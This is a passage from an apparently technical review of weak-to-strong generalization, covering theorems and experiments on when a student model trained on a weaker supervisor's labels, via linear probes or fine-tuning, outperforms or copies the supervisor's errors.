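Charikar and colleagues' experiments on molecules show how imperfect features increase a student's error on real data. The student was MolBERT, a language model for molecules, with a linear head on frozen features. Eight small transformers supervised it in predicting lipophilicity, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. With perfect features and enough data, the student's error would equal the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher, on values between about 0.9 and 1.2. This predicted error was still useful for choosing between supervisors, since the supervisor-student pair with the lowest prediction also had the most accurate student. Computing it requires an estimate of the supervisor's true error, and so at least some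 correct labels.

In simulations where the model with better features supervised the one with worse features, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. The same happened with the eight-layer network as the student when both models were pretrained on little data, because it then learned worse features than its two-layer supervisor. A trainer therefore cannot tell from the misfit alone whether the student did better or worse than its supervisor.

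### Cross-entropy and yes-or-no tasks

Most experiments on language models use yes-or-no tasks, in which the models output probabilities and training minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this case. They compare two probabilities p and q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

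KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, but swapping them changes its value. The triangle argument still works for KL and for the wider family of Bregman divergences. If the class of students is convex and contains the truth, the student's cross-entropy on correct labels is lower than the supervisor's by at least the average of KL(S‖W).

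Ordinary probes do not quite meet this theorem's conditions, for two reasons. Standard training minimises KL(W‖S), where W is the supervisor and S the student, but the theorem requires KL(S‖W). Also, a probe for a yes-or-no task passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which makes the class of probes non-convex. For example, averaging a steep sigmoid that rises at −1 with one that rises at 1 gives a curve with two steps, which no single probe can produce.

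Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training a weighted average of k probes on the same frozen features to minimise KL(S‖W). The inequality then holds up to an error of order 1/√k.

Their general theorem also covers an ordinary probe if one applies it to the log-odds, which are linear in the features. It gives

KL(S‖T) ≤ KL(W‖T) − KL(W‖S)

where T is now the true probability and each term is an average over inputs. The misfit here is the quantity that ordinary training minimises. The errors, however, have the truth in second place, unlike the usual test loss, and they become infinite if the correct answer is certain. So this version is of little use for questions with definite answers.

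Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students, averaging 100 probes on each student's frozen features. Every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor on all four text datasets, and larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem rules out if the student's features can represent the truth exactly. They could not, since students trained on correct labels also had a noticeable loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju scored the supervisor and student against the best predictions the student's features allowed, gain and misfit agreed much more closely. The theorem concerns only the loss, so these results don't guarantee better accuracy.

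### Errors the supervisor cannot avoid

The misfit theorem takes the supervisor's errors as given. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives them from the supervisor's features, so the features of both models determine which errors the student copies.

They divide each model's features into a main part, which a finite training sample represents well, and a remainder spread thinly over many directions. In practice the main part tends to be the directions with high variance. Let y be the list of correct answers on the student's n training examples. The matrix P_w keeps the part of such a list that the supervisor's main features can express, and P_s does the same for the student. (Regularisation makes both matrices shrink what they keep, so they are not exact projections.)

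A supervisor trained on correct labels learns roughly P_w y, so it misses (I − P_w)y, where I is the identity matrix. The student then picks up the part of this error that its own main features can express, P_s(I − P_w)y. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on correct labels is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

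The harmful errors are therefore those that the supervisor cannot avoid with its features and that the student's main features can express. If regularisation is light and the features are well behaved, the student's total error is roughly this copied error plus the error of the strong ceiling. Narrower student features reduce the copied error but usually raise the ceiling's error.

The formula also suggests a way to compare supervisors without correct labels, by calculating the most that P_s(I − P_w) can stretch a vector. This number was strongly correlated with the student's error when 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT and when 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one, with only the student's head trained in both cases. The correlation also held when 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, where Xue and colleagues fine-tuned all of the student's weights but computed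 the number from its features before fine-tuning. They treated the cut-off for the main features and the strength of regularisation as adjustable settings, so it is less clear how well the number would predict results for an untried pair of models.

### Fitting every weak label without copying the supervisor

A probe with more features than training examples can usually fit every weak label exactly, including the wrong ones. Its misfit on the training set is then zero, but it can still disagree with the supervisor on new inputs, and the misfit theorem concerns disagreement over all inputs. When a probe fits the wrong labels exactly and still generalizes well, statisticians call it benign overfitting.

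Xue and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature mixes y with independent noise ζ, also of variance 1. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which has a mean squared error of 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.40. The student has y as one feature, plus a huge number of random features, each with tiny variance.

Among all heads that fit the weak labels, training finds the one with the smallest weights. This head therefore fits the 0.6y that all labels share with a single weight of about 0.6 on y. The rest of each label, 0.49ζ, differs from example to example, and the head fits it with the random features. When the number of random features is much larger than the square of the number of examples, each example's random features are almost orthogonal to those of every other example. The head can then store a separate correction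 for each example without much effect on its predictions for other inputs.

On a new input, the stored corrections add up to almost nothing, and the student predicts about 0.6y. Its mean squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the supervisor. This improvement of 0.24 exactly equals the mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor on new inputs.

The supervisor's use of ζ is a systematic error, since it comes from how the supervisor represents the input. The student does not copy this error because none of the student's high-variance features tracks ζ. If one did, the student would make the same error on new inputs.

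### How many weak labels lead to copying

The number of weak labels also matters, and more is not always better. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* analyses a student that fits every weak label with the smallest possible weights. On a new input its output is proportional to λx\* + g, where x\* is the hidden quantity whose sign is the correct answer and g is independent Gaussian noise. If x\* and g both have variance 1, the student's accuracy is

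½ + arctan(λ)/π

The supervisor in the two-input example has λ = 0.8/0.6, which gives its 79.5%.

In this analysis, the supervisor trains on n correct labels and the student on nᵘ weak ones, with u greater than 1. As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 50% if u is below a threshold and 100% if u is above it. The threshold depends on how strongly each model's features emphasise the right direction. The paper proves this only when the number of weak labels is below an upper limit.

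The paper also predicts, but does not prove, a third outcome, in which the student imitates the supervisor. This should happen when the supervisor relies on a wrong direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features, and there are enough weak labels for the student to learn it. It should also happen once weak labels greatly outnumber features.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a version of this last point for regression in which both models use the same p features and train without a weight penalty until they fit their data. If the student trains on at least p weak labels, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. With m < p labels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in a random m-dimensional subspace, and it tends to keep more of the high-variance directions.

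Whether this helps depends on how the variance is distributed. If all directions have the same variance, the student loses signal and error in equal proportion and does not improve. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−α) and the supervisor's training labels were noisy. For α between 1 and 2 and large p, the student beats the supervisor for any fixed ratio m/p. For α between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only if the ratio is above a threshold. The paper also cites an empirical study of language models in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

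A probe's small number of features protects it against errors outside their span, but also means it needs fewer labels to copy errors inside the span. If its 4,096 features can express the supervisor, about 4,096 soft labels are enough for an exact copy. Full fine-tuning adjusts far more weights than any such dataset has labels. Under Tomihari and Sato's small-change approximation, a fully fine-tuned student behaves like a probe whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, which is how several of these papers apply their results to fine-tuning. Such a student can fit every label without copying the supervisor exactly.

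### Errors from the supervisor's own noisy training data

Some of a supervisor's errors come from noise in its training labels, and would have been different with another training set. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculate how much of this variance a student inherits. Their supervisor learns from n labels with noise of variance σ², using features that span d_w dimensions. The student learns from N weak labels, using features that span d_s dimensions. The overlap between the two sets of features, d_o, ranges from zero to the smaller of d_s and d_w. For Gaussian features,

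supervisor variance = σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student variance = σ²[d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

Where the student's features overlap with the supervisor's, the student inherits all of the supervisor's variance, however many weak labels it trains on. Elsewhere, the supervisor's errors act like independent noise and can average out over many examples.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations with d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. With those values and 1,000 weak labels, the formula gives the following shares of the supervisor's variance.

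| Overlap | Inherited with 1,000 weak labels | Inherited with unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions | 14.5% | 5% |
| 90 dimensions | 50.5% | 45% |

In the simulations with an overlap of 10, the student could beat both its supervisor and a copy of the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's n labels. With an overlap of 90, it beat only the supervisor. When the label noise was as small as the error from imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to beat even the supervisor.

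That failure matters for systematic errors, which are part of the bias, not the variance. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus the error of the best head on the student's features. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a student to average out a supervisor's consistent preference for long answers.

They also tested linear probes on estimating people's ages from photographs of their faces. The student used frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and the supervisors used features from several ResNet image models. The student recovered more of the performance gap when there was less overlap. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern for fine-tuned language models, which gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own.

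### Early stopping and the quadratic limit

A student with frozen features can also avoid errors its features can express, if training stops before it learns them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more random units. It can reproduce the supervisor completely, so the misfit theorem does not guarantee any gain after full training.

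The supervisor's function is a sum of components, and the student learns them at different speeds. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−λt)

of each component, where λ measures how prominent that component is in the student's features. If the truth consists of prominent components and the supervisor's errors are mostly in the others, the student learns the truth first.

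Suppose a student has both inputs from the earlier example as features, with x₁ at full size and x₂ scaled to a tenth of its size, so λ is 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. At time 5 the student has learned almost all of the supervisor's 0.8x₁ but only 5% of its 0.6x₂, and the student's error is 0.043. By time 100 the error is 0.18, and with unlimited training it reaches the supervisor's 0.40. If the two sizes are swapped, the student learns the supervisor's error first, and its own error at time 5 is 1.28. Early stopping therefore depends on good features, as the misfit theorem does.

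For linear networks with suitable inputs, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can be as small as the square of the supervisor's, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, they obtain an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, assuming the random features behave like Gaussian ones. In their simulations, the exponents were 2.03 for linear networks and 1.85 for ReLU networks.

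They also prove that no stopping time can do better than a quadratic improvement. If the truth has a mean square of 1 and the supervisor has trained to the lowest error its features allow, then

student error ≥ ¾ × (supervisor error)²

A slightly sharper form of the bound shows that a student can learn only a little from a very weak supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.9, the student's error is at least 0.65, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. A quadratic lower bound on error still holds for a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, although the constant falls from ¾ to ¼.

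This limit does not apply to the probe on x₁ in the earlier example because its supervisor was not optimally trained. The probe's error was 0.04, below the 0.12 that the limit would give (¾ of 0.40²). The supervisor's outputs are too large, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowers its error from 0.40 to 0.36. A probe on x₁ trained on the rescaled labels learns 0.64x₁ and has an error of 0.13, which is consistent with the limit. The rescaled supervisor is more accurate in squared error but produces a worse student. The rescaling makes no difference for yes-or-no answers, since it changes no signs.

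Two papers from 2026 develop this account. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression trained with one pass of stochastic gradient descent, and describes the student as a filter for the noise that training left in the supervisor's weights. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that ReLU networks reach the full quadratic improvement when the true function has a single level of complexity (a spherical harmonic of one degree), assuming the features behave like Gaussian ones. When the true function mixes several levels, the improvement can fall short of quadratic, because training long enough for the student to learn the complex parts can also let in errors that stopping earlier would have kept out.

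## Theory of students whose features change during training

Full fine-tuning changes a model's features, so the results for frozen features apply to it only if the features barely change. In that case, fine-tuning is a kind of linear probing with far more features.

### Fine-tuning as a probe on gradients

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights and θ₀ its value after pretraining. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the trained model is approximately

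f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. It doesn't depend on the training labels, so it acts as a fixed feature vector, and θ − θ₀ acts as the head. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights then amounts to probing with eight billion features. These include the ordinary probe's features, because the derivative of vᵀg_B(x) with respect to the head v is g_B(x). A fine-tuned student can therefore copy any error that a probe can, and usually many more.

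The student learns some of the supervisor's errors sooner than others, though. In the earlier two-axis example, the correct weights were (2, 2), the supervisor's were (3, 2), and pretraining had left the student one feature with weights b = (1, 1). Suppose the head starts at v = 1. The gradient features are then x₁ + x₂, x₁ and x₂, which can express any pair of weights, so training ends at the supervisor's (3, 2). But the student learns the average of the two weights three times as fast as the difference between them. When its weights average 2, the correct value, they are about (2.15, 1.85), and it has learned only 31% of the difference between the supervisor's weights.

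The ratio of the two speeds in this example is (v² + ‖b‖²)/v². Making the head ten times smaller and the feature ten times larger leaves the initial predictions unchanged but raises the ratio from 3 to about 20,000. The opposite rescaling lowers it from 3 to almost 1, so the student copies the error almost as fast as it learns the truth. This is another reason to doubt LP-FT on weak labels, because the probing stage enlarges the head.

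For linear regression on random features, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features, controls how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. With 20,000 weak labels, features are scarcer for a probe, and labels are scarcer for a fully fine-tuned student. In the paper's model, when labels are scarcer, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels lies within a bounded range.

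### When the approximation fails

The approximation can fail in the same example. If the head starts at 0, changing b has no immediate effect on the output, so the gradient features for b are zero and the approximation predicts the probe's solution. With the first axis labelled 2 and the second absent from training, that solution is (2, 2), but fine-tuning ends at (2, 1.25). The approximation captures none of this feature distortion because the distortion comes from v and b changing together.

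Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound how far the weights can move when training includes a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for leaving their pretrained values. After training for a time t under squared loss,

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LR(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where L limits how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and R is the distance between the pretrained model's outputs and the training labels. Without the penalty, the bound becomes 2LRt and grows for as long as training continues. It is also looser when the weak labels are far from what the pretrained model already predicts. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its linear approximation but can make it less accurate.

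Whether ordinary fine-tuning stays in this range is an empirical question. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (2021) calls the approximation inaccurate in general, but says it can work because the weights tend to stay near their starting values. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malladi and colleagues in which language models showed this behaviour in some cases but not others, and a meaningful prompt was critical. Sun and Raskutti use the gradient view to explain why a few passes over the data are usually enough in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026).

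*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the approximation that the student's features stay fixed, and finds that a student with enough regularisation can outperform a supervisor trained with too little. Results based on this approximation can't describe a student that learns a useful feature during training.

### Learning hard signals from easy examples

A student can sometimes learn new features from examples that its supervisor labelled correctly using simpler ones. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for an artificial binary classification task. Each input has three patches in random order, two containing signals that depend on the correct label and one containing noise. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each label. A hard signal is also a vector specific to one label, but it can appear with a plus or a minus sign. An input's two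 signals can be both easy, both hard, or one of each.

The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. It can't assign the same label to both a vector and its negative, so it is right only half the time on hard-only inputs. The student has a second layer and ReLU units, so one unit can detect the vector and another its negative. The student starts from random weights, and training changes only its first layer, whereas linear probing trains only the last layer.

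The architecture allows the student to copy the supervisor exactly, using one unit with the supervisor's weights and an opposing unit with their negatives. The student can do better because the supervisor uses the easy signals in mixed inputs to label almost all of them correctly, so the student sees the hard signals in those inputs with correct labels. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of inputs were mixed and 30% were hard-only. Hard-only inputs contain two hard signals each and have wrong labels half the time, so about two thirds of all hard signals came with a correct label.

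The supervisor trained on 5,000 correctly labelled examples and reached 85.1% accuracy, about the most a linear model can achieve on this mix. The student's result depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75, it fitted every weak label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's. Oh and colleagues call this harmful overfitting.
- With 2,000, it mostly memorised noise at first, but saw enough hard signals to beat the supervisor in the end. This is benign overfitting.
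- With 20,000, its test accuracy became nearly perfect early on, while it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels. Further training improved the fit to those labels and lowered test accuracy.

For the first two cases, Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

n p_b² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p_b the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signals, σ the noise level and d the patch size. The student generalizes well above one constant and fails below another. With the simulation's settings, the quantity is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000.

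For the third case, they prove that there is a stopping time at which the student gives the correct answer on every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In their runs, accuracy later declined, often to the supervisor's level or below, but they did not prove this. Their explanation is that correctly labelled examples contribute little to the gradient once the student fits them, while mislabelled ones keep contributing. The minority of wrong labels can then outweigh the majority and make the student unlearn the hard signals.

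The student's initial success depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. On hard-only inputs, the supervisor's answers are unrelated to the hard signals. If a different supervisor mislabelled all of these inputs, two thirds of the hard signals would appear with the wrong label, and the student would probably learn to predict the wrong label from them.

Oh and colleagues also tested handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, surrounded each image with noise, and paired digits that were both odd or both even. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. Each model trained for 300 passes, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

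| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points between runs, so the pattern only weakly supports the theory.

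### Keeping features that the weak labels do not use

Oh and colleagues' student has no pretraining to lose. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask whether a pretrained student can learn one task from weak labels without damaging its features for others. They model a reward, a score for a response to a prompt, as a sum over K tasks:

r\*(x) = Σₖ r\*ₖ(θₖ · x)

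Each task depends on the input x through a single direction θₖ. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a subspace of s dimensions, with s much smaller than the full dimension d, but has not found the direction itself. It has also sorted the student's neurons into groups, one for each task. The supervisor is a small network that has learned the target task's direction almost exactly and has learned nothing about the other tasks.

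The student draws nearly all its training inputs from the target task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The student clips each score z to a small range, replaces it with z·eᶻ, and takes one gradient step per input. Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^(3/2) steps (ignoring logarithmic factors), a constant fraction of the target neurons point close to the right direction. The number of steps doesn't depend on d because pretraining has already ruled out most directions.

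The student learns features from the weak labels, but the theorem doesn't prove that it becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task. The guaranteed alignment with the true direction is no better than the supervisor's. The student's advantage over its supervisor is that it learns the target direction and still has its features for the other tasks.

The student's features for other tasks survive if their neurons overlap little with the target subspace and those tasks either have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the reward. Standard supervised fine-tuning can destroy these features. In Awano and Suzuki's version, the same student trains on correct scores for inputs spread over all d dimensions. Neurons for a related task may then start out closer to the target direction than the target neurons, so they reach it first and lose their original feature.

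One simulation used d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3. A random direction in the target subspace typically had a correlation of only 0.09 with the target. After 10,000 steps on weak labels, the target neurons that met the theorem's conditions had an alignment of about 0.95 with the target, and the other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own feature. After 20 million steps of standard fine-tuning, the target neurons had still not converged, while the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target.

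The two procedures differ in their inputs and in how they transform the scores, as well as in their labels, so comparing them does not show that weak labels protect features better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki also expect that regularisation could prevent the forgetting.

The result shows that fine-tuning need not damage features. In Kumar and colleagues' model, features change only along the training directions, which causes distortion because the same head must work for all inputs. Features also change only along the training directions here, but the other tasks are unharmed because the training inputs lie almost entirely in the target subspace and the other tasks have their own neurons.

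Awano and Suzuki avoid the problem of a shared head partly by not analyzing the second layer. They note that fitting it to the weak labels would drive the output weights of the other tasks' neurons towards zero, since the supervisor gives no signal about those tasks. The student's output would then no longer use those features, though they would remain in the network and a new probe could be trained on them.

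### Why the starting point matters

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the student as a single direction w of length 1. The correct answer is f(v\* · x), where v\* is the true direction and f has no linear or quadratic trend, as with z³ − 3z. If w starts out random, it is almost orthogonal to v\* in high dimensions, and training on a number of examples proportional to the dimension makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. The strong ceiling is therefore below the supervisor.

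Pretraining, which they model as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most, can place w close enough to v\* for training to work. Within a region around v\*, the gradient of the weak-label loss satisfies

∇L_weak(w) · (w − v\*) ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

where μ measures the pull towards the truth and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can bend the gradient. The pull is certain to win while the student is further than φ/μ from v\*. Yao and colleagues prove that the bound on the student's expected squared distance from v\* shrinks towards a floor of 2φ²/μ², plus a term for the randomness of gradient steps.

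A student that starts in this region will end closer to the truth than a supervisor outside it. If the supervisor is inside the region, the theorem does not guarantee a gain. The weak-label gradient is zero at the supervisor's position, so by the inequality, the supervisor is within φ/μ of v\*, and the floor is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from v\*.

Their simulations give a similar picture. The supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 improved further, then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's level during long training. These students were already closer to the truth than the supervisor before training on weak labels, so a separate test is more informative. In that test, a student that started further from the truth than the supervisor also overtook the supervisor, provided the learning rate was suitable.

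Yao and colleagues then trained students from 154 checkpoints (saved stages of pretraining) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The labels came from models with about one billion weights. The tasks were to predict which chat reply people would find more helpful and which reply was more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Accuracy rose with more pretraining, then levelled off.

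Over the first 50 checkpoints, the accuracy of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels predicted how well the weakly supervised student would do. The table shows the share of the variation in student accuracy (R²) that probe accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss each account for.

| Model and task | R², probe accuracy | R², evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
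| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because both accuracies rise during early pretraining. It is also unclear how much the correlation reveals about full fine-tuning, because the paper describes the students as linear heads on a frozen model in its main text but as fine-tuned in its appendix. If the main text is right, the table mostly compares probes trained on correct labels with probes trained on weak ones.

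Oh and colleagues' student succeeds from a random start, whereas Yao and colleagues claim that pretraining is necessary. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. In Oh and colleagues' model, a ReLU unit gets a useful gradient from any signal it already responds to slightly. Yao and colleagues choose a function for which a random start provides almost no useful gradient, and they limit their claim of necessity to language models.

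### Assumptions that may not hold for language models

- The gradient-feature view needs the weights to stay near their pretrained values, and ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty that keeps them there.
- Oh and colleagues and Awano and Suzuki study two-layer networks and train only the first layer, and Yao and colleagues train a single direction. Fully fine-tuning a language model changes many layers and the head together.
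- The supervisors' errors are convenient. They are unrelated to the hard signals in Oh and colleagues' model and very small in Awano and Suzuki's. A small language model's errors can be both frequent and learnable.
- Awano and Suzuki's student chooses its own inputs, almost all of them relevant to the target task, and has separate neurons for each task. In the standard experiment the trainer supplies a fixed dataset, and tasks may share neurons.
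- All three feature-learning models use Gaussian inputs or Gaussian noise, which makes irrelevant variation easy to average out. In text, irrelevant properties such as length can be correlated with the correct answer.
- Yao and colleagues assume a target with no linear trend. Linear probes do better than chance on many language tasks, which suggests that these tasks have one, and a student might then need less help from its starting point than the theory implies.

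## Experiments on language models: probe accuracy against fine-tuned accuracy

In theory, a probe is the better student when its frozen features can express the right answers but not the supervisor's mistakes. Experiments on language models suggest that the features often cannot fully express the right answers, so a probe would be at a disadvantage even if every label were correct. Most of the direct evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments on the GPT-4 family and EleutherAI's 2024 replication with open models.

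### Results for fine-tuned students

Nearly all of the fine-tuned students that Burns and colleagues trained beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

- On text classification, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with the size of both models.
- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.
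- On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Their published probing results on language models all concern text classification, where fine-tuning already worked best, so they don't indicate whether a probe would help on chess or preferences, where there was more room for improvement.

### One model trained five ways

In the most informative comparison, Burns and colleagues trained the strong model in five ways on a subset of the text datasets, varying whether they froze the features and which labels they used. All the probes took the model's final activations as input.

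| Features | Labels used for the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, frozen | Weak | Below 72% |
| Pretrained, frozen | Correct | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Weak | Noticeably below 78% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels, then frozen | Correct | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | Correct | 82% |

The gap between 72% and 82% means that for most of these tasks, no weighted sum of the final activations performs nearly as well as the best solution the model can learn.

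The two students trained only on weak labels matter most for choosing a method, but Burns and colleagues show their results only as bars in a chart, without printed values. They state that each student did worse than the same method with correct labels, and that the fine-tuned student was noticeably worse than the 78% version. These statements alone don't settle which student was better, because the fine-tuned student could have scored 70% and the probe 71%. But elsewhere in the paper they say fine-tuning gives better results than probing.

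An average over tasks can also hide tasks on which a probe is good enough. If the model already represents a task's answers linearly, the gap between the two ceilings would be small, and a probe would lose little accuracy by leaving the features unchanged. The averages do not show how many such tasks there were.

### Better features behind a biased output

The 78% version and the 72% probe differ only in their features, since both classifiers learned from correct labels. The higher accuracy therefore shows that fine-tuning on weak labels, some of them wrong, made the right answers easier for a linear classifier to extract. This fine-tuning closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

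The 78% version differed from the student fine-tuned on weak labels only in its classifier. The student's features therefore contained more information about the right answers than its own classifier used. Part of the damage from the weak labels was in the last layer, which had learned to weight the features to fit those labels.

An invented example shows how wrong labels can improve features. Suppose a pretrained model has three independent features, each equal to 1 or −1: whether the question asks for a gas, whether the answer names a gas, and whether the answer is long. An answer is right exactly when the first two features agree. The supervisor labels short answers correctly but marks every long answer as right, so 75% of its labels are correct.

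| Student | What it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | Nothing, because no single feature predicts the right answer | 50% |
| Probe on weak labels | To accept long answers | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | To accept long answers and short answers that match the question | 75% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | To accept answers that match the question | 100% |

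To fit the labels on short answers, the fine-tuned student has to learn a new feature that shows whether the question and answer agree. The student still copies the supervisor's mistake exactly, but a classifier trained on the student's features with correct labels can put all its weight on the new one. In a sense, the probe trained on weak labels does worst, because it can learn only the supervisor's mistake from its features.

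The last row of the table assumes that the new feature also tracks agreement for long answers. A network could fit the weak labels without this, by learning a feature that responds only to short answers that match, and then a new classifier could not recover the correct labels for long answers. The 78% result suggests that real fine-tuning preserves or creates at least some information that is not needed to fit the weak labels.

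The weak labels may not account for the whole improvement. A language model's final activations are used to predict the next word, and any further training on the task's text might make them more useful for judging answers. Burns and colleagues found a similar effect on chat preferences when they trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, before fine-tuning it on weak labels. This extra stage improved PGR by roughly 10% to 20%, even when the ceiling model had gone through the same stage. Burns and colleagues do not report fitting a probe on correct labels after text-only training, which would show how much of the rise from 72% to 78% came from the weak labels.

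The result also led Burns and colleagues to suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the task more linear, then applying a probe-based method to the new features. An ordinary probe trained on the same weak labels would probably add little, because the fine-tuned model's last layer is already a linear classifier fitted to those labels. In the invented example, such a probe would go back to accepting every long answer. The second step needs something the first lacked, such as a small set of correct labels or a loss that does not simply reward agreement with the supervisor.

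### Last-layer retraining on image models

Burns and colleagues connect the 78% result to earlier work on image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training images in the standard version show the bird on the expected background, so a network can do well in training by using the background.

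They fully fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of a bird dataset with different shares of images whose background matched the bird. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, first with the original backgrounds and then with plain grey ones.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
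|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that never saw a bird on the wrong background could recognise the birds almost perfectly when the backgrounds were removed. Its features represented the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background, so retraining only that layer can help. Kirichenko and colleagues do this by fitting a new linear classifier on a small set of images in which the background doesn't predict the label.

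Grey backgrounds are an imperfect test because a network might also treat a blank background as a cue. So they also trained networks on pairs of stacked images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image, and fitted logistic regression to the final features using balanced data. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, the regression predicted the harder image's class almost as well as a network trained without the cue. When the digit always matched, the regression could still predict the class if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

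In the experiment by Trivedi and colleagues, fine-tuned models lost much of their accuracy when digits stopped matching photographs. This loss shows that the output relied on the digit, but not that fine-tuning erased the features' information about the photograph. With 95% or 99% matching digits, much of that information may have survived.

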